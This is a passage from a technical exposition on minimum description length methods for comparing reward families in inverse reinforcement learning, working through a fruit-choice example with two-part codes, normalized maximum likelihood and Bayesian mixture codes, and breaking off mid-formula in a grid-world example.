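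The order reverses on the probability scale, where the information is n/(p(1 − p)) and the best spacing is 0.23 for apples and 0.38 for berries. (Grünwald's tutorial gives p(1 − p) as the information about the probability, but that is the formula for the log-odds.) The cells are nearly the same on both scales. Near 90%, a step of 2.58 in the weight corresponds to a step of about 0.23 in the probability. An analyst who follows the rule therefore no longer gets a different grid just by changing coordinates.

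The same calculation extends to richer choices. An option with three extra apples contributes 9p(1 − p) to the information I, since each unit of weight then shifts the reward difference by three. Choices between an apple and a berry would depend only on the difference between the two weights, so the weights could not be treated separately. The information then becomes a matrix, and its determinant replaces I. Coding several weights jointly also allows cells of other shapes, but the savings are small. Hexagonal cells would save 0.06 bits on the two fruit weights, by the constants that Makalic and Schmidt list.

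### The range and the prior

The formula determines the spacing, but the analyst still has to choose R. Doubling the range still adds one bit per weight, so it lengthens the two-weight family's code more. With a range of −8 to 8, that family's lead shrinks to 0.62 bits, and it disappears once the range extends beyond about 12 in each direction. A weight of 12 describes an agent that refuses an apple about once in 160,000 offers. Few analysts would want a range that wide, so the choice of range is fairly harmless in this example.

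A range is a prior that treats all weights inside it as equally likely. With any other prior, the number of bits needed to name a cell depends on how much prior probability the cell holds. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 suits an analyst who expects weak preferences. Under this prior, the apple weight of 2.20 takes many bits to encode. The totals become 35.03 and 34.46 bits, and the two-weight family leads by only 0.57 bits.

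If the analyst instead treats all probabilities of taking a fruit as equally likely, the totals are 35.25 and 33.74 bits, a lead of about 1.5 bits. In the crude codes with two bits per value, switching from equal steps in the weight to equal steps in the probability shifted the comparison by more than 3.5 bits and reversed the result. With calculated spacings, the same switch shifts it by about 0.1 bits. Most of the earlier disagreement came from where the grid values happened to fall, and averaging over positions in the cell removes this effect. Because of the averaging, 35.83 and 34.21 are expected lengths, and a particular grid may give shorter or longer ones.

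### A spacing the receiver can know

The spacings in the table depend on the agent's observed rates, which the receiver does not know. In practice the sender would use Wallace and Freeman's solution, a spacing that depends on the stated weight and not on the data. For 20 choices, the values would be about 1.55 apart near a weight of 0 and 2.58 apart near 2.20. Sender and receiver can both build this uneven grid in advance from the number and kind of choices alone. Grünwald and colleagues explain that using this spacing is reasonable because a slightly wrong spacing adds only a small penalty. They dispute how Wallace and Freeman assign codewords to the cells, which affects the weight selected, but they also conclude that the spacing should shrink as 1/√I.

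### Large samples and small ones

The derivation also treats the loss of fit as a parabola, which holds only across narrow cells. *Asymptotic theory and first-order bias of the Wallace–Freeman estimator* (Makalic and Schmidt, 2026) gives conditions under which the result is exact in the limit. Among other things, the information must grow without bound, the prior must be continuous and positive throughout the allowed region, and the code must have many cells, each with a small probability.

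Twenty apple choices are far from that limit. The range holds only about three cells of width 2.58. A cell centred on the best apple weight runs from 0.91 to 3.49, which corresponds to a 71% to 97% chance of taking the apple. The parabola gives a loss of 2.16 bits at either edge, but the actual losses are 3.03 bits at the lower edge and 1.55 at the upper. These errors nearly cancel, so the average loss over the cell is 0.75 bits, close to the formula's 0.72. But if the agent had taken every apple, the best weight would be infinite and its information zero, so the formula would give an infinitely wide cell.

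For repeated yes-or-no choices, the spacing rule can be compared with an exact answer. Makalic and Schmidt's 2022 introduction lists the two-part codes with the shortest average length for up to 30 choices, assuming that every probability is equally likely beforehand. These codes group the possible counts of yes answers and give each group one probability. With 20 choices, the best code allows five values: 0, 0.175, 0.525, 0.85 and 1. The spacing rule would divide the same scale into about four cells, so it does well even with this few choices.

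Under this code, the agent that took 18 apples and 12 berries gets a probability of 0.85 for apples and 0.525 for berries, and the latter corresponds to a berry weight of 0.10. Reversing the roles of taking and refusing produces a second code, with the values 0, 0.15, 0.475, 0.825 and 1 and the same average length. This code assigns 0.475 to the 12 berries, which makes the berry weight −0.10. So one code implies that the agent likes berries, and an equally good one implies that it dislikes them. Makalic and Schmidt say that such ties have no practical consequence, since every optimal code is efficient and its values are feasible. That is fair for prediction, where 47.5% and 52.5% are close, but the sign could mislead someone who reads the weight as a statement of what the agent wants.

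Exact codes of this kind are also hard to find. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, and Makalic and Schmidt know of no general algorithm for more than one parameter. An analyst with more complicated reward functions has to use the approximation.

### Why two-part codes waste bits

Even with the best spacing, a two-part code leaves codewords unused. The fine code from the crude procedure first states the fraction of apples taken, and the shortest description of the actual record starts with 18/20. But the code also has a longer codeword for that record after every other fraction except 0/20 and 20/20, and those codewords are never used.

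Grünwald and colleagues describe a method, found by Rissanen in 1996, for recovering the unused codewords. The sender states the weight that gives the record its shortest description, so a receiver that has decoded the weight can rule out every record for which another weight would give a shorter one. The second part therefore needs codewords only for the remaining records. The analyst adds up the probabilities that the stated weight gives to these records and divides each probability by the sum. Since the sum is normally below 1, every remaining record gets a higher probability and a shorter codeword.

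Stating the fraction 18/20 leaves only the records with exactly 18 apples taken. At a 90% chance per apple, these records have a combined probability of 0.285, so the original code assigned more than 70% of its probability to records that the fraction rules out. Dividing their probabilities by 0.285 saves 1.81 bits. The same step saves 2.48 bits for the berries and 2.79 bits for the one-weight family, which uses the single fraction 30/40.

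The repair saves less on a coarse grid, because each stated weight then covers most of the records it makes probable. With two bits per weight, and ties going to the positive weight, it saves 0.04 bits for the one-weight family and 0.21 for the two-weight family. The one-weight family had the shorter code before the repair, at 34.50 bits to 34.64, but the two-weight family has the shorter code afterward, at 34.43 bits to 34.47. A lead of 0.04 bits is too small to trust much, but the original lead of 0.14 was no more trustworthy, since it depended partly on codewords that no sender would use.

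### The enumerative code

Applied to the fine code, the repair gives a very simple result. All records with 18 apples taken have the same probability, so once the receiver knows the count, they all get codewords of the same length. The sender states how many apples the agent refused, which is one of 21 numbers, and then which two choices those were, out of 190 possible pairs. In general, for n choices of which k are refusals, this takes

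log₂(n + 1) + log₂ C(n, k) bits,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k choices out of n. The apples take 4.39 + 7.57 = 11.96 bits and the berries 4.39 + 16.94 = 21.33, so the two-weight family needs 33.30 bits in all. The one-weight family needs 5.36 + 29.66 = 35.02. The lead of the two-weight family grows from 0.23 bits before the repair to 1.72 after it, close to the 1.62 that the calculated spacing gave.

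*Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions* (Boullé, Clérot and Hue, 2018) compares this code, called the enumerative code, with normalized maximum likelihood (NML), the refined code whose excess over the best fit is the same for every record. In long records, the enumerative code uses about twice as many bits for the parameter as NML does, but its second part is shorter because it only has to distinguish records with the same count. For long records, the enumerative code is shorter overall when the rate of taking is between about 11% and 89%, by as much as 0.65 bits when the rate is near one half. NML is shorter for very lopsided records. Among the 1,024 possible records of ten choices, NML is shorter only for the two in which every choice is the same.

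A code that is shorter for most records does not necessarily detect preferences better. Boullé and colleagues also used both codes to decide whether a coin is biased, calling it biased if the code needed less than one bit per toss. With a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, the enumerative code needed 96 tosses to reach a 50% chance of detecting the bias, while NML needed 126. But the enumerative code also wrongly called fair coins biased about 60% more often than NML did.

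For reward inference, a fair coin corresponds to an agent that doesn't care about fruit. Offered fruit 40 times, such an agent would take it at least 26 times or at most 14 times in 8% of records, and the enumerative code would select the one-weight family over coin-flipping in all of these. With the calculated spacing on a range from −4 to 4, the threshold is one choice stricter on each side and the error rate is just under 4%. Which code is preferable depends on whether it is worse to miss a weak preference or to invent one, but the comparison shows that not every two-part code is poor. Grünwald similarly notes that, for families with many parameters, the best two-part code is about as short as NML, and he attributes the problems with two-part codes to the much cruder ones that people use in practice.

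The enumerative code is short partly because its second part does not use the softmax rule. A weight of 2.20 allows an agent to refuse one apple or three, but once the sender states a count of two, no other number of refusals is possible. The count still identifies a best-fitting weight, but the sender no longer encodes the choices with it. The code also depends on having many choices of the same kind. If every choice offered a different bundle of fruit, the analyst could learn little about the weights from a count of refusals, and would have to compute Rissanen's sum over a much less convenient set of records.

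The best precision is even harder to calculate for reward functions computed by neural networks, because an analyst would have to set the precision of a very large number of weights that affect one another. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) study neural networks in general. They give this difficulty as a reason to avoid two-part codes, and instead use a code that does not include the weights.

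## Normalized maximum likelihood for reward families

To compare reward families without stating any weights, the analyst needs a single code for each family. Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) chooses the code that uses the same number of extra bits, compared with the best-fitting reward function in the family, whatever the agent does.

### Equal regret on every record

A code's regret on a record is the number of bits it uses beyond the best fit, which is the shortest code length that any reward function in the family gives to the choices. No code can have zero regret on every record, because its probabilities would have to add up to more than 1.

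Suppose an agent is offered an apple twice. If it takes both apples, a large enough weight on apples brings the probability of that record arbitrarily close to 1, so the best fit is a probability of 1. A large negative weight does the same if the agent refuses both. If the agent takes one apple and refuses the other, the best weight is 0 and the record has probability 1/4. The best fits for the four possible records add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 2.5. Dividing each by 2.5 gives the NML probabilities, which are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Every record then takes log₂ 2.5 ≈ 1.32 bits more to encode than it would under its best fit. A code that treats the four records as equally likely has no regret on the two mixed records but 2 bits of regret on each of the others.

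In general,

P_NML(record) = best fit to this record / sum of best fits to all possible records.

Shtarkov proved in 1987 that the NML code has the smallest worst-case regret of any code. If S is the normalizing sum, NML has a regret of log₂ S on every record. The probabilities of any other code also add up to at most 1, so that code must give at least one record a lower probability than NML does. Its codeword for that record is longer than NML's, so its worst-case regret exceeds log₂ S.

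The quantity log₂ S is the parametric complexity of the family, and the description length under NML is

bits for the choices at the best fit + parametric complexity.

The complexity depends on the family and the choices offered, but not on what the agent did, so the analyst can compute it before seeing the record. Grünwald and Roos explain without mentioning codes why the complexity term protects against overfitting. A family's NML probabilities add up to 1, so a family that can fit almost any record assigns little probability to the one observed.

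### The forty fruit choices

Twenty apple offers allow about a million different records, but the best fit depends only on how many apples the agent takes. The analyst can therefore group the records by count and add up 21 terms. The 190 records with 18 apples taken each have a best fit of 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², so together they contribute 0.285. The counts 0 and 20 contribute 1 each. The sum is 6.29, so the complexity is 2.65 bits. When one weight covers all 40 choices, the sum is 8.61 and the complexity is 3.11 bits.

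In the two-weight family, the analyst can fit the apple choices and the berry choices separately. The sum over all pairs of records is then 6.29 × 6.29, and the two complexities add up to 5.31 bits. *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* (2026) gives the general version of this result. In logistic regression, which is the softmax rule with two options, the sum splits into a product of one-weight sums when the choices fall into balanced blocks with one weight each.

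| Family | Bits for choices | Complexity | Total | Complexity by the approximation | Total by the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipping | 40.00 | 0 | 40.00 | 0 | 40.00 |
| One weight | 32.45 | 3.11 | 35.56 | 2.99 | 35.44 |
| Two weights | 28.80 | 5.31 | 34.11 | 4.97 | 33.77 |
| A weight for every choice | 0 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 13.03 | 13.03 |

The second weight saves 3.65 bits on the choices and adds 2.20 bits of complexity, so the two-weight code is 1.45 bits shorter and gives the record about 2.7 times the probability that the one-weight code does. This lead is modest. If the agent had taken 17 apples and 13 berries, the second weight would have saved only 1.57 bits, and the one-weight code would have been shorter.

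The enumerative code, which encodes the number of refusals and then which choices they were, describes the same record in 33.30 bits with two weights. This is shorter than the NML description because NML minimizes the worst-case regret rather than the length for any particular record. If the agent had taken all 20 apples, NML would use 2.65 bits to describe those choices and the enumerative code would use 4.39.

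In the last row of the table, every choice has its own weight, so the reward function merely restates the record. The fit is perfect whatever the agent does, so the sum of best fits is 2⁴⁰ and the complexity is 40 bits. The total is the same as for coin-flipping. With NML, we can therefore see that this family explains nothing, without having to limit the number of weights.

### The approximation by Fisher information

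When the sum is too long to compute, analysts usually approximate the complexity by a formula that Rissanen published in 1996:

(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √det I(w) dw.

Here k is the number of weights, n is the number of choices, and I is the Fisher information per choice, averaged over the choices. The integral runs over all the weights that the family allows. For a single fruit weight, the information is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of taking the fruit, and the integral of its square root over all weights is π. The formula gives 2.49 bits for 20 choices, which is 0.17 bits too low, and 2.99 bits for 40, which is 0.12 too low. The two-weight family still has the shorter total code under the formula, but by 1.67 bits instead of 1.45.

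The first term contains the same half a logarithm per weight as a two-part code with the best spacing. The integral replaces the range that the analyst had to choose for that code. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, describes the integral as a volume, which is larger when a family contains more distributions that could be told apart using the data. The exact sums can be interpreted similarly. A sum of 6.29 for 20 apple choices means roughly that six apple weights can be distinguished using the record. This is close to the five values used in the best two-part code for 20 choices.

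The formula assumes many choices for each weight. With one weight per choice, it gives a complexity of 13.03 bits, about a third of the true figure, so the family that merely restates the record would win easily. The analyst cannot detect this error from the formula alone.

Varied offers can also raise the complexity of a family. Suppose each of the 40 choices asked the agent to trade apples for berries at a different rate. Each choice would then correspond to a different line through the origin in the plane of possible apple and berry weights, with acceptance on one side and refusal on the other. Forty such lines cut the plane into 80 sectors, and large weights within a sector make one record almost certain. At least 80 records would therefore have a best fit of 1, and the complexity would be at least log₂ 80 = 6.32 bits. With the original offers, only four records have a best fit of 1,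 and the complexity is 5.31 bits. For d weights and n choices known in advance, *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* finds that the worst-case complexity grows on the order of d log(en/d).

*Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) notes that for many families the leading growth of the sum does not depend on which situations arise. This is some reassurance for long records, but at 40 choices a difference of one bit is most of the margin between the two families.

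### Flexibility without extra weights

NML measures what a family can fit, and the number of weights is often a poor guide to that. Suppose the analyst is sure in advance that nobody dislikes fruit, and so allows only weights of zero or more. The number of weights stays the same, but the best fit for any record with fewer than 10 of the 20 apples taken is now a weight of 0, which gives the record a probability of 2⁻²⁰. The total contribution of these records to the sum falls from 3.06 to 0.41. The complexity falls from 2.65 to 1.87 bits for 20 choices and from 3.11 to 2.26 bits for 40.

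The agent in the example took more than half of each fruit, so its best weights were already positive and the fit does not change. The totals become 34.72 bits for one weight and 32.53 for two, and the two-weight family's lead grows from 1.45 bits to 2.18. The constraint shortens the two-weight code more because it applies to two weights instead of one. The approximation exaggerates this effect because it neglects the records whose best weight lies on the boundary. It halves the integral for each constrained weight and so removes a whole bit, although the true savings are 0.79 and 0.84 bits.

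As with any code, this larger lead is legitimate only if the analyst ruled out dislike before looking at the choices.

Fitting the noise level also adds flexibility. A crude code can omit the bits for a fitted noise level, but NML cannot omit its effect, because NML complexity depends on the predictions the family can make, not on which parameter the analyst adjusts. With the reward fixed at one unit per piece of fruit, varying the noise level from zero upwards produces every probability of taking fruit between 50% and 100%. A non-negative weight produces the same range, so the complexity is again 2.26 bits. If the analyst fits both an unrestricted weight and the noise level, the complexity stays at 3.11 bits because the second parameter adds no new predictions.

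Cueva finds similar effects in economists' utility functions, which are reward functions. In one application, people plan their moves in a two-person game where each player can cooperate or defect. The altruism family has one weight, for how much a player values the partner's payoff. The inequity-aversion family has two, for how much a player dislikes being behind and being ahead. Converted to bits, the complexity is 1.98 for altruism and 1.93 for inequity aversion, so the family with more weights is slightly less flexible. Both families can make three of the eight possible plans certain, so the difference comes from how well they fit the other five. A purely selfish family with no reward weights still has a complexity of 1.17 bits, because its noise level is a free parameter.

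The gap can be much larger. Cueva also compares two theories of how people value lotteries, each with two parameters. In the version of expected utility theory he uses, both parameters bend the same utility curve. In the dual theory, one parameter changes the shape of a curve that distorts probabilities and the other raises or lowers it. For the same 50 lotteries, the complexity is 2.71 bits for expected utility theory and 7.39 bits for the dual theory.

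The complexities also depend on the lotteries. The complexity of a one-parameter version of expected utility falls from 3.61 bits to 0.27 when the payoffs are close together, because the utility curve then hardly affects the answers. Similarly, if 39 of the 40 fruit offers were apples and one was a berry, the second weight would add 0.98 bits of complexity instead of 2.20, because a single choice can reveal little about the berry weight.

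NML does not, however, count the bits needed to specify the family. In a family with one weight, where an apple is always worth two berries, the best value of a berry is 0.86 and the choices take 29.82 bits. The approximation gives a complexity of 3.06 bits, hardly more than for equal weights, and the total of 32.89 is shorter than the 33.77 for two free weights. This is a good result if the analyst had the ratio in mind from the start. If the analyst tried several ratios and kept the best, the ratio is a fitted parameter that the complexity leaves out. Grünwald and Roos deal with this by adding the length of a codeword for the family. If the ratio was one of 16 that the analyst was equally ready to use, naming it takes 4 bits and the total rises to 36.89.

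### Coordinates and range

NML gives exactly the same result on the weight scale and the probability scale, whereas the result of a crude code depended on which scale the analyst divided into equal cells. An apple weight of 2.20, odds of 9 to 1 and a 90% chance of taking the apple all express the same prediction, and the sum of best fits depends only on predictions. The approximation also doesn't depend on the scale, since on the probability scale the information becomes 1/(p(1 − p)), and the integral of its square root from 0 to 1 is again π.

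NML also doesn't require a limit on the weights when the agent makes a fixed number of choices from finite sets of options. There are finitely many possible records, and each has a best-fit probability of at most 1, so the sum is finite even if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Restricting the weights to between −4 and 4 would lower the complexity for 20 choices only from 2.65 bits to 2.51, because softmax probabilities beyond that range are so close to 0 or 1 that larger weights add few new predictions. The two-weight family leads by 1.56 bits with the restriction and 1.45 without it, so the analyst has little reason to impose it.

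An agent that takes every apple is not a problem either, because the best-fitting probability is 1 even though the best-fitting weight is infinite.

### Which records were possible

The sum covers every record that could have occurred, so the analyst has to know what those records were, including how many choices they contain. If two apple offers are planned, NML gives an agent that took the first apple a probability of 0.80 of taking the second. If three are planned, the probability is 0.79. The code for three choices therefore does not extend the code for two, and an analyst who keeps observing has to rebuild it.

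The stopping rule can matter more than this small difference suggests. Suppose the analyst had planned to keep offering apples until the second refusal, which came on the twentieth offer. The record and its best fit would be the same as before. But the possible records would now include every length from two upwards, and those of length m add about 0.54/m to the sum when m is large. These terms add up without limit, so the complexity would be infinite. Setting a maximum number of offers in advance would make it finite.

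In a sequential environment, the agent's actions also change which situations arise. Suppose the agent is first offered an apple. If it takes the apple, the next offer is a berry, and if it refuses, the next offer is another apple. The two-weight family can perfectly fit an agent that takes the apple, whether or not it then takes the berry, so each of these two sequences has a best fit of 1. Refusing both apples also has a best fit of 1, and refusing the first but taking the second has a best fit of 1/4. The sum is 3.25, and the complexity is 1.70 bits. If the second offer were always a berry, the sum would be 4 and the complexity 2 bits. The one-weight family has a complexity of 1.32 bits in both cases.

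So for an agent that takes the apple and then the berry, the second weight adds 0.38 bits of complexity in one environment and 0.68 in the other. The agent saw the same offers and made the same choices in both environments, which differ only in what would have followed a refusal. Statisticians who hold that inference should depend only on the observed data will object. An analyst who judges a code by its worst case has to consider data that did not occur, but the objection is fair when NML is used to measure evidence about a particular agent.

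*Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (Liu, Attias and Roy, 2024) works out the general theory. It represents an environment as a tree that specifies the next situation for every sequence of past choices, and adds up the best fits along all the paths through the tree. If the environment is unknown and may respond in any way to past choices, the smallest achievable worst-case regret is the logarithm of this sum for the least favourable tree. In the example with two offers, where either could be an apple or a berry, this is 2 bits for the two-weight family. A version of NML that updates its predictions as each situation arrives achieves the smallest worst-case regret, but it still needs the number of rounds in advance.

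A researcher inferring rewards often knows the environment's dynamics, which determine the tree, and so need not assume the worst case. If chance also affects the path, as when wind pushes a robot off course, the researcher can multiply each path's best fit by the known probability of the chance events along it.

Experimenters can sometimes avoid the problem by asking for plans. In the game that Cueva analyses, each person stated in advance what they would do as first mover, in reply to cooperation, and in reply to defection. There are eight such plans, which are all the possible data for one person, whatever the partner does. But this works only for agents that can state a plan and would follow it.

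### The cost of the sum

Grouping the records by count kept the sum in the fruit example to 21 terms. If every choice offered a different bundle, the analyst might have to find the best weights separately for each of 2⁴⁰ records, about a trillion. Sequential tasks are worse because finding the best weights for even one action sequence means repeatedly calculating the long-run reward of each action, and an agent with four possible moves at each of 15 steps has about a billion possible sequences.

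Sampling is of limited help in computing the sum. Liu and colleagues show that the sum equals an average over randomly generated records. For n yes-or-no choices, each record comes from fair coin flips and contributes its best fit multiplied by 2ⁿ. But for 20 apple offers, the two records in which the agent accepts every offer or none make up 32% of the sum, and a random draw produces one of them only about once in 524,000 tries. An ordinary simulation would nearly always miss both and underestimate the complexity.

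Recent work treats computing the parametric complexity as an open problem. *Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code-Length on Riemannian Data Spaces* (2025) describes this quantity as generally intractable. According to *The Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Regular Non-Smooth Models* (2026), researchers have historically avoided calculating it directly. That paper develops a direct method, without large-sample approximations, for a broad class of non-smooth models. For sequential prediction, Liu and colleagues suggest replacing the exact sums with bounds that are easier to compute, although this increases the regret. They list faster algorithms as future work.

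### Infinite complexity and luckiness functions

When actions are continuous, the sum becomes an integral, which is often infinite. Suppose an agent sets a thermostat 20 times, and its reward falls by half the square of the distance, in degrees, from its favourite temperature. Under the softmax rule with a noise level of 1, the settings follow a bell curve centred on the favourite, with a standard deviation of one degree. The best-fitting favourite always equals the average setting, so records that average 20 degrees contribute as much to the integral as records that average 2,000, and the complexity is infinite.

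If we limit the favourite temperature to a range R degrees wide and count only records whose average falls inside it, the complexity is ½ log₂(n/2π) + log₂ R. With 20 settings and a range of 8 degrees, this is 3.84 bits. Doubling the range adds one bit, as it did in the crude code. Grünwald and Roos consider such limits unsatisfactory because it is unclear where to put them.

A free noise level causes the same problem. If the noise can shrink towards zero, the family can place an arbitrarily narrow and tall peak on the observed actions. Cueva therefore sets a lower bound on the noise. In one experiment, people valued each lottery by choosing from 20 equally spaced amounts, so he sets the bound at the error this spacing introduces, about 1.4% of the distance between the lottery's two payoffs. That bound has a clear justification, but for a second data set he estimates the bound from the answers,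 which makes the complexity depend on the record it is supposed to help judge.

The modern form of NML, as Grünwald and Roos present it, replaces hard limits with a luckiness function v(w), which states a preference among parameter values. The analyst multiplies the fit of each value by v(w) before looking for the best, and does so for every possible record:

P(record) = max over w of [P(record | w) v(w)] / the same maximum summed over all possible records.

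The values of v do not have to add up to 1, but the sum in the denominator has to be finite. For the thermostat, a bell-shaped v centred on 20 degrees, with height 1 and a standard deviation of 2, gives a complexity of about 3.2 bits. Regret now varies between records. The record of an agent whose settings average 21 degrees takes about 3.3 bits more than under its best fit, and the record of one whose settings average 26 takes about 9.6 more. The analyst is lucky if the agent likes ordinary room temperature, and otherwise needs more data to reach the same conclusion.

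A luckiness function looks like a Bayesian prior, but Grünwald and Roos interpret it differently. A high value of v at some temperature can express the analyst's hope of describing agents with that temperature well from little data, even if the analyst doesn't believe the agent has it. They also show that the two-part codes of crude MDL are close to a special case, in which v is the probability matched to each codeword on the grid and zero everywhere else. This makes explicit the freedom the analyst already had in crude MDL to choose a code for the weights, and some of that freedom is unavoidable for continuous actions.

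They advise keeping v constant when that makes the complexity finite and the analyst has no clear prior knowledge, as with the fruit choices. Otherwise, they suggest setting aside the first few observations, letting v(w) be the probability of those observations under w, and comparing families on the rest. In the example, one thermostat setting is enough to make the complexity finite. This default gives the analyst less discretion, but setting aside a different observation can change the totals, and so possibly the winner when the margin is small.

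## Averaging over reward weights and predicting choice by choice

With NML, the analyst has to list every record that could have occurred, and has to rebuild the code if the number of choices changes. Averaging over the reward weights avoids both problems. The analyst spreads prior probability over the weights in a family, works out how probable each weight makes the agent's behaviour, and averages these probabilities using the prior. For a prior p(w), the description length is

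−log₂ ∫ P(behaviour | w) p(w) dw.

Averaging over reward weights gives a Bayesian mixture code. The message contains no weight, so the analyst never has to round one. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out that a prior density at an exact parameter value is not a probability, so its logarithm alone is not the length of a codeword. A two-part code therefore has to state the weight to a finite precision.

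### Adding up the fits

On a grid of weights, the integral becomes a sum of P(behaviour | w) p(w) over the grid values. A two-part code uses only the largest term, because the sender names a single weight. The mixture adds all the terms, none of which is negative, so it gives the behaviour at least as high a probability as the two-part code with the same prior. Its description of the behaviour is therefore never longer.

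The mixture saves more bits over the two-part code when more grid values fit well. With two bits per weight, the allowed values are −3, −1, 1 and 3. In the one-weight family, a weight of 1 fits so much better than the rest that the mixture takes 34.50 bits, the same as the two-part code. In the two-weight family, an apple weight of 1 makes the apple choices about a quarter as probable as a weight of 3 does, and including it saves 0.35 bits. Averaging over the berry weight saves another 0.03 bits. The two-weight total falls from 34.64 to 34.26 bits, so the mixture selects two weights, whereas the two-part code on the same grid selected one.

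Averaging also removes the penalty for writing weights too finely. At eight bits per weight, the two-part totals were 40.45 bits for one weight and 44.80 for two, because each codeword had to identify one of 256 values. A mixture over the same values takes 35.57 and 33.69 bits, because neighbouring weights predict nearly the same behaviour and their contributions add up. Even with the calculated spacing, the two-part code takes 35.83 and 34.21 bits, about a quarter of a bit per weight more than the mixture.

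### Jeffreys' prior

The analyst still has to choose p(w). One option is Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. For a single fruit weight, this gives a density of 1/(π√(p(1 − p))) on the probability p of taking the fruit. On the weight scale, it is a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, with half its probability between −1.76 and 1.76 and 90% between about −5.1 and 5.1. The prior is the same whether the analyst derives it from the weights or from the probabilities.

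With this prior, the forty fruit choices take 35.45 bits under one weight and 33.83 under two. NML gave 35.56 and 34.11. The agreement follows from an approximation that Grünwald and Roos give for mixture codes on long records. Near its best value ŵ, the fit falls away like a bell curve whose width depends on the Fisher information. The integral is then proportional to the height of the curve times its width times the prior density at ŵ. In bits, for k weights and n choices, the total is

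best fit + (k/2) log₂(n/2π) + ½ log₂ det I(ŵ) − log₂ p(ŵ).

The last two terms normally depend on the record. Under Jeffreys' prior, p(ŵ) is √det I(ŵ) divided by its integral over all weights, so the information at ŵ cancels and only the logarithm of the integral remains. The result is Rissanen's approximation to the NML complexity, which is the same for every record. For the one-weight family, the approximation is 2.99 bits, and the mixture actually uses 3.00 bits more than the best fit.

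The approximation assumes that the best-fitting probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. If the agent had taken all 20 apples, the Jeffreys mixture would have used 3.00 bits for those choices and NML 2.65. This gap grows toward half a bit as the number of apples increases.

A mixture with a fixed prior depends only on what the agent did. If the analyst had planned to keep offering apples until the second refusal, the NML complexity would have been infinite, but the mixture total would have been the same. Using Jeffreys' prior loses part of this advantage, because that prior is computed from the Fisher information, which depends on which choices the analyst plans to offer.

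### How wide a prior

A flat prior over a wide range of weights can reverse the comparison, even though it looks like the cautious choice for an analyst who knows little about the agent.

| Prior | One weight | Two weights | Lead of two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on the probability of taking fruit | 35.02 | 33.30 | 1.72 |
| Jeffreys | 35.45 | 33.83 | 1.62 |
| Flat on weights from −5 to 5 | 35.89 | 34.28 | 1.61 |
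| Flat on weights from −20 to 20 | 37.89 | 38.27 | −0.38 |
| Flat on weights from −100 to 100 | 40.21 | 42.91 | −2.70 |

The first three priors give similar leads. Beyond ±5, each doubling of the range adds about one bit per weight, as it did in the two-part codes. The one-weight family overtakes the two-weight family at about ±15.4. Beyond about ±86, coin-flipping, at 40 bits, beats both, and the analyst will conclude that an agent that took fruit 30 times out of 40 does not care about fruit. A vague prior therefore acts like excess precision in a two-part code, adding bits for every weight whatever the agent does.

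A Bayesian can reply that nobody believes the widest prior. It puts 95% of its probability on weights beyond ±5, where the odds of the likelier choice exceed 148 to 1, and only 2.2% on weights under which the agent takes fruit between 10% and 90% of the time. Someone who really expected such extreme agents should be very surprised by this record, and the long description correctly measures that surprise. On this view, the mistake was to call the prior cautious, and the remedy is a prior that reflects what the analyst actually expects of rewards. With the noise level fixed at 1, the analyst can work this out from expected choices. For example, expecting agents to take a fruit they like between 60% and 95% of the time means expecting weights between 0.41 and 2.94.

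The reply helps less when the analyst has no such expectation, perhaps because the reward concerns a feature nobody has studied before. Grünwald and Roos describe a way to use even a flat prior over all weights from minus to plus infinity, which is not a probability distribution. As with their default luckiness function for NML, the analyst sets aside some early choices, in this case enough to turn the prior into a proper distribution. For a fruit weight, these must include at least one acceptance and one refusal.

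If the analyst sets aside one apple taken, one apple refused, one berry taken and one berry refused, the other 36 choices take 29.98 bits with one weight and 27.62 with two, so the two-weight model leads by 2.36 bits. But this agent refused only two apples, and the first refusal might not have come until the tenth apple. Setting aside those ten apples and the same two berries leaves 28 choices. These take 25.78 and 24.45 bits, so the lead shrinks to 1.33. The method removes the arbitrary range, but the order of the choices now affects the lead.

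### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Bayesian methods for inferring rewards already provide the ingredients of a mixture code. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) combine a prior over reward functions with a softmax model of the expert's actions to obtain a posterior distribution over rewards. They prefer a distribution to a single estimate because a robot that has to act safely should account for the reward functions that remain possible.

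By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

P(reward | behaviour) = P(behaviour | reward) p(reward) / P(behaviour).

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the mixture probability, so its negative logarithm is the description length of the behaviour under the whole family. The usual software never computes this denominator. Bajgar and colleagues sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves between candidate rewards by comparing their probabilities, and the denominator cancels in every comparison. The samples show which rewards in a family are plausible, but they do not directly measure how well the family as a whole compresses the behaviour.

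Planning takes most of the computing time. The softmax model requires the long-run value of each action, and the first Bayesian method, from 2007, solved a complete planning problem for every reward function it tried, of which there can be thousands. ValueWalk, a method by Bajgar and colleagues, instead proposes the long-run values and calculates the immediate rewards from them, which takes much less computation. This makes the posterior easier to sample, but calculating a description length still requires the denominator.

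### Four goals in a grid world

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compute such denominators exactly for a very small set of rewards. They ask whether an observer should describe a system as an agent, which pursues a goal, or as a device, which responds to its inputs by a fixed rule. They take the distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and treat it as relative to the observer. A thermostat, for instance, is about equally easy to describe either way.

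In their test world, a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon is a possible goal with a prior weight of 1/4, and the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 everywhere else. The researchers work out the best moves from every position for every goal. They assume that an agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. All wrong moves are equally likely, unlike under the softmax rule, where small mistakes are more likely than large ones.

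Instead of fitting the error rate ε, Orseau and colleagues give it a flat prior from 0 to 1 and integrate it out. For T moves with m errors, the integral has a closed form, and its length in bits is

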